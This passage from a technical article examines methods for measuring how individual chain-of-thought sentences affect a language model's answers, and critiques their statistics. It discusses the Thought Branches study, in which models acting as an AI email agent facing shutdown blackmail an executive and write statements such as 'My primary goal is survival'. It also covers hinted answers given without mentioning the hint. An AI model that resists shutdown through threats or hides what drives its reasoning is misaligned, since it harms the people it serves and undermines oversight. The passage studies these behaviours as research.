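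Blocking attention takes one pass over the trace for each sentence. The average trace has 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, so the network processes about 600,000 tokens, but it reads them in parallel instead of generating them one by one. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter et al., 2026) proposes another method that needs little compute. It scores how earlier steps affect the log-probability of the later steps that the model actually wrote, and the number of passes is proportional to the number of steps. Because this method is a form of rescoring, it can't show that the model would have reasoned differently without a step.

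To study types of sentences, an analyst can spread the rollouts over many traces. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Thought Branches* with Qwen3-8B, which had to decide whether to interview job applicants. They generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé, resampled once from each sentence, grouped similar sentences and averaged the change in the rate of "yes" answers. For one résumé, the reminder that the question was only whether to interview the applicant raised the rate by 7.5 percentage points. For another, the remark that the applicant spoke English and Spanish lowered it by 5.9 points.

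### When the idea comes back

Replacing a sentence doesn't guarantee that its idea is gone. If the model writes something else at sentence 13 but proposes the decimal conversion at sentence 20, the final answer may stay the same, which gives sentence 13 a low score. The rollout shows that the model would have produced the idea anyway, but it gives little evidence of what would happen without the idea.

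Macar and colleagues measure this tendency as resilience, the number of times an idea survives resampling:

1. Resample from the position of the target sentence.
2. Find the sentence in the new text that is most similar to the target.
3. If the similarity is above the threshold, add one to the count, move to that sentence and resample from there.
4. Stop when no sentence is similar enough, or when the count reaches a limit.

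They also define a stricter score, called counterfactual++ importance. It keeps a rollout only if no sentence in it resembles S, at the original position or anywhere later:

counterfactual++ importance(S) = KL[ p(outcome | nothing like S appears) ‖ p(outcome | S) ]

The ordinary score measures the effect of writing the sentence at that point, while the stricter score is meant to measure the effect of the idea the sentence expresses.

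### The blackmail study

Macar and colleagues applied both scores to a test scenario in which a model plays Alex, an AI agent that handles email for a company. The emails reveal that the company will wipe Alex at 5 pm and that Kyle Johnson, the executive in charge, is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose him, and their reasoning often includes statements such as "My primary goal is survival." The researchers asked whether these statements contribute to the decision to threaten him.

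Thought Branches used 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four models: a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Qwen3-235B, a Llama Nemotron model and DeepSeek-R1. It sampled 100 rollouts per sentence, and another language model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

On the ordinary score, all sentence types looked about equally important. On the stricter score, planning sentences stood out, while self-preservation statements scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. These statements also had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds of resampling. Macar and colleagues conclude that self-preservation statements are more like after-the-fact rationalisations than causes of the blackmail.

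The reported scores are surprisingly small. With six categories and 100 rollouts on each side, a sentence with no effect should score about 0.05 by the bias formula for KL divergence, which is 17 to 50 times the reported values. The stricter score drops some rollouts, so its expected bias is larger. Even if only two of the six outcomes occurred, the bias would be 0.01, which is still above the reported values.

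There are at least two possible explanations. The researchers may have pooled rollouts from many sentences before computing the divergence, although their formulas define it for one sentence at a time. Pooling about 2,500 rollouts on each side would reduce the bias to 0.002. Alternatively, nearly all rollouts from many positions may have ended the same way. The bias formula would then overstate the bias, because the rare outcomes are missing from both samples. In that case, the low scores would partly reflect the choice of traces in which the model had already settled on blackmail, so no sentence could change much.

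A KL divergence of 0.002 corresponds to a change in the blackmail rate from 50% to about 53%. With 100 rollouts on each side, the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The reported scores therefore can't precisely measure the effect of a single sentence. At most, they show that self-preservation statements had little effect on average.

The comparison between sentence types also has a problem, because the stricter score uses many rollouts when an idea is easy to remove and few when it is resilient. Suppose 80 of 100 rollouts survive the filter for a self-preservation statement and 10 survive for a plan. With six categories, the expected bias is 0.06 for the statement and roughly 0.28 for the plan, even if neither has any effect. The study reports the same ordering. Using the same number of rollouts for every sentence would remove most of this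 difference, as would subtracting the score between two samples drawn from the same starting point.

### What the filter selects

Keeping only some rollouts can also change the result, even when the samples are large. The ordinary score selects rollouts by their first new sentence. This is harmless because the rest of the rollout comes after that sentence, and the selection is equivalent to sampling a replacement from the sentences the model might write that differ from S. The stricter score selects rollouts by their whole text, including parts that are related to the outcome.

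Suppose a sentence states a plan to threaten Kyle, and 60 of 100 rollouts end in blackmail whether that sentence is kept or replaced. A model that blackmails Kyle will usually write down such a plan at some point, so suppose 55 of the 60 blackmail rollouts contain it, as do 5 of the other 40. The filter keeps the 40 rollouts without the plan, of which 5 end in blackmail. The blackmail rate falls from 60% to 12.5% and the plan scores 0.49, even though replacing the original sentence had no effect.

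High scores for plans are therefore weak evidence that writing the plan caused the blackmail. If self-preservation statements tended to accompany blackmail, dropping the rollouts that contain them would have lowered the blackmail rate and raised their score. Their low score therefore suggests that they had little association with blackmail, provided that the estimates are sound.

Macar and colleagues also inserted self-preservation statements at various points in the reasoning, and the blackmail rate hardly changed. This supports their conclusion more directly than the KL divergence results do, because a difference between two rates isn't biased upwards. If the rate was already high, though, it couldn't have risen much.

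### Handwritten and resampled replacements

Researchers often test reasoning by inserting sentences of their own. Macar and colleagues compared sentences that the model could plausibly have written at a given point with sentences that were handwritten, taken from other models or taken from the same model in other contexts. The inserted sentences expressed doubts, ethical concerns and similar thoughts that might discourage blackmail. To get the plausible ones, they sampled many continuations from that point and kept those whose embeddings matched the intended meaning.

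On average, all three alternatives changed the rate of blackmail very little. The resampled sentences had larger and more consistent effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. A second scenario, about whistleblowing, gave similar results.

The researchers also checked how the text right after each insertion responded to it, as a percentage of insertions:

| Task | Inserted sentence | No effect | Acknowledged | Changed the plan |
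|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Handwritten | 24.5 | 10.7 | 64.7 |
| Blackmail | Resampled | 11.4 | 21.1 | 67.4 |
| Whistleblowing | Handwritten | 14.0 | 7.5 | 78.5 |
| Whistleblowing | Resampled | 7.1 | 5.5 | 87.4 |
| MATH problems | Handwritten | 9.2 | 26.2 | 64.7 |
| MATH problems | Resampled | 32.3 | 12.6 | 55.1 |

In the two decision tasks, the model ignored handwritten sentences about twice as often as resampled ones. On the mathematics problems, it ignored resampled sentences more often, although their average effect was slightly higher (3.84 versus 3.49 on a scale from 0 to 5). Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context.

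Resampled sentences may work better partly because they are more specific, not only because they are more plausible. The resampled "However, that's speculative" responds to the idea just before it, while a handwritten insertion such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could apply to anything. Either way, a small effect from a handwritten edit is poor evidence that the reasoning doesn't matter.

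### Signed effects and fresh starts

KL divergence doesn't show whether a sentence made an answer more or less likely, and it also counts changes among answers other than the one of interest. Suppose the answers 19, 20 and 21 have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 before a sentence and 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 after it. The KL divergence is 0.42, even though the probability of the correct answer, 19, hasn't changed.

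*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a signed score, which reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage. It is the probability of the original final answer after a step, minus its probability just before the step. The score uses no similarity filter, so it doesn't become unstable when the model nearly always writes the same next step.

They sampled 50 rollouts per step from small Qwen3 models. Because testing every step separately would produce many false positives, they looked for lasting jumps in the probability across the whole trace. They counted a step as consequential if they were 95% sure that it changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2% of steps qualified in Qwen3-1.7B with thinking mode off, and a smaller share qualified with it on.

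The most consequential types of step only partly match those in *Thought Anchors*. In correct answers, expressions of uncertainty were again among the most consequential. With thinking on, calculations were too. With thinking off, the other leading type was self-checking, which had scored low in the earlier study. The two studies used different models and different scores, so the comparison can't show which difference is responsible. It does suggest that planning steps aren't always important.

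Important steps are also hard to recognise by reading them. In one geometry problem, steps 220 and 305 both suggested there might be a mistake. Step 220 had no effect, but step 305 led the model to a sign error and raised the probability of its final answer from 52% to 94%. When Du and colleagues asked language models to find the consequential steps from the text, the best model scored about a ninth of the maximum possible given sampling noise.

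A limit on rollout length can also create false jumps. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) cut traces at various points and let two small models continue for about 1,000 tokens of reasoning. Success often rose suddenly at some point, which looked like a breakthrough. But in several cases the model could solve the same problem from almost the beginning of the trace when it had 4,096 tokens. The rise occurred where the remaining work became short enough to fit within the lower limit.

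To separate the two explanations, Bulut compared each partial trace with a fresh start that had the same total number of tokens. Only 1 of 178 problem-model combinations showed a large advantage for the partial trace that a fresh start with a moderate budget couldn't match. For long traces, continuing still beat starting again in all nine cases where an exact comparison was possible, mostly because it saved computation.

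This is less of a problem for *Thought Anchors*, which compares a sentence with replacements at the same position, so both sets of rollouts have about the same amount of reasoning left. Noise affects both designs. Bulut cites August 2026 work by Bigelow and colleagues, which found that much of the apparent token-to-token change in such estimates is sampling noise.

### Whether a stated reason is a rationalisation

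A rationalisation is a reason someone gives for a decision they made on other grounds. If a stated reason is a rationalisation, removing it should have little effect, but little effect doesn't prove that the reason is a rationalisation.

The sentence "My primary goal is survival" may be redundant, because removing it leaves the emails about the shutdown in the prompt, which also tells the model to consider what its situation means for its goals. A model that blackmailed Kyle to avoid the shutdown could do so without writing that sentence, just as the spam filter still flags an email after one of two suspicious phrases is removed. Macar and colleagues say their result isn't definitive evidence about whether self-preservation plays a role in current models.

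Influence can also be spread over many sentences. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They picked 40 traces that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, moved longer and longer parts of each trace into a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 answers each time. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. They call this "nudged reasoning", a genuine but biased process rather than a made-up justification.

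The rise is expected, since any trace that ends in a given answer must make that answer more likely along the way. But because the rise is gradual, every sentence could have a score near zero even though the trace as a whole determines the answer.

Even reasoning that the model needs can score low at every step. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that evaluates a logical expression step by step and always gets it right. Rollouts from every starting point reach the same answer, so no step has any advantage, although the model might fail without the intermediate results.

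Their own test with hints shows how hard it is to tell the cases apart. They asked Qwen3-1.7B to judge who was in the wrong in 100 everyday conflicts. Without a hint, 58% of the traces contained at least one consequential step, compared with 15% when the prompt suggested an answer. The hint evidently made the answer almost certain from the start. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) similarly reports that reasoning often has little effect on an outcome that researchers can predict from early in the text.

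Forcing an early answer helps here, although it is a weak measure of importance. If the model gives the same answer before any reasoning, it didn't need the reasoning to reach that answer. If its forced answer is often wrong but its rollouts nearly always reach the right one, the model depends on the reasoning even though no single sentence stands out. In the blackmail scenario, the analyst could also remove the emails about the shutdown. If blackmail then became rare, the threat to Alex would matter to the decision even though the sentences about survival don't.
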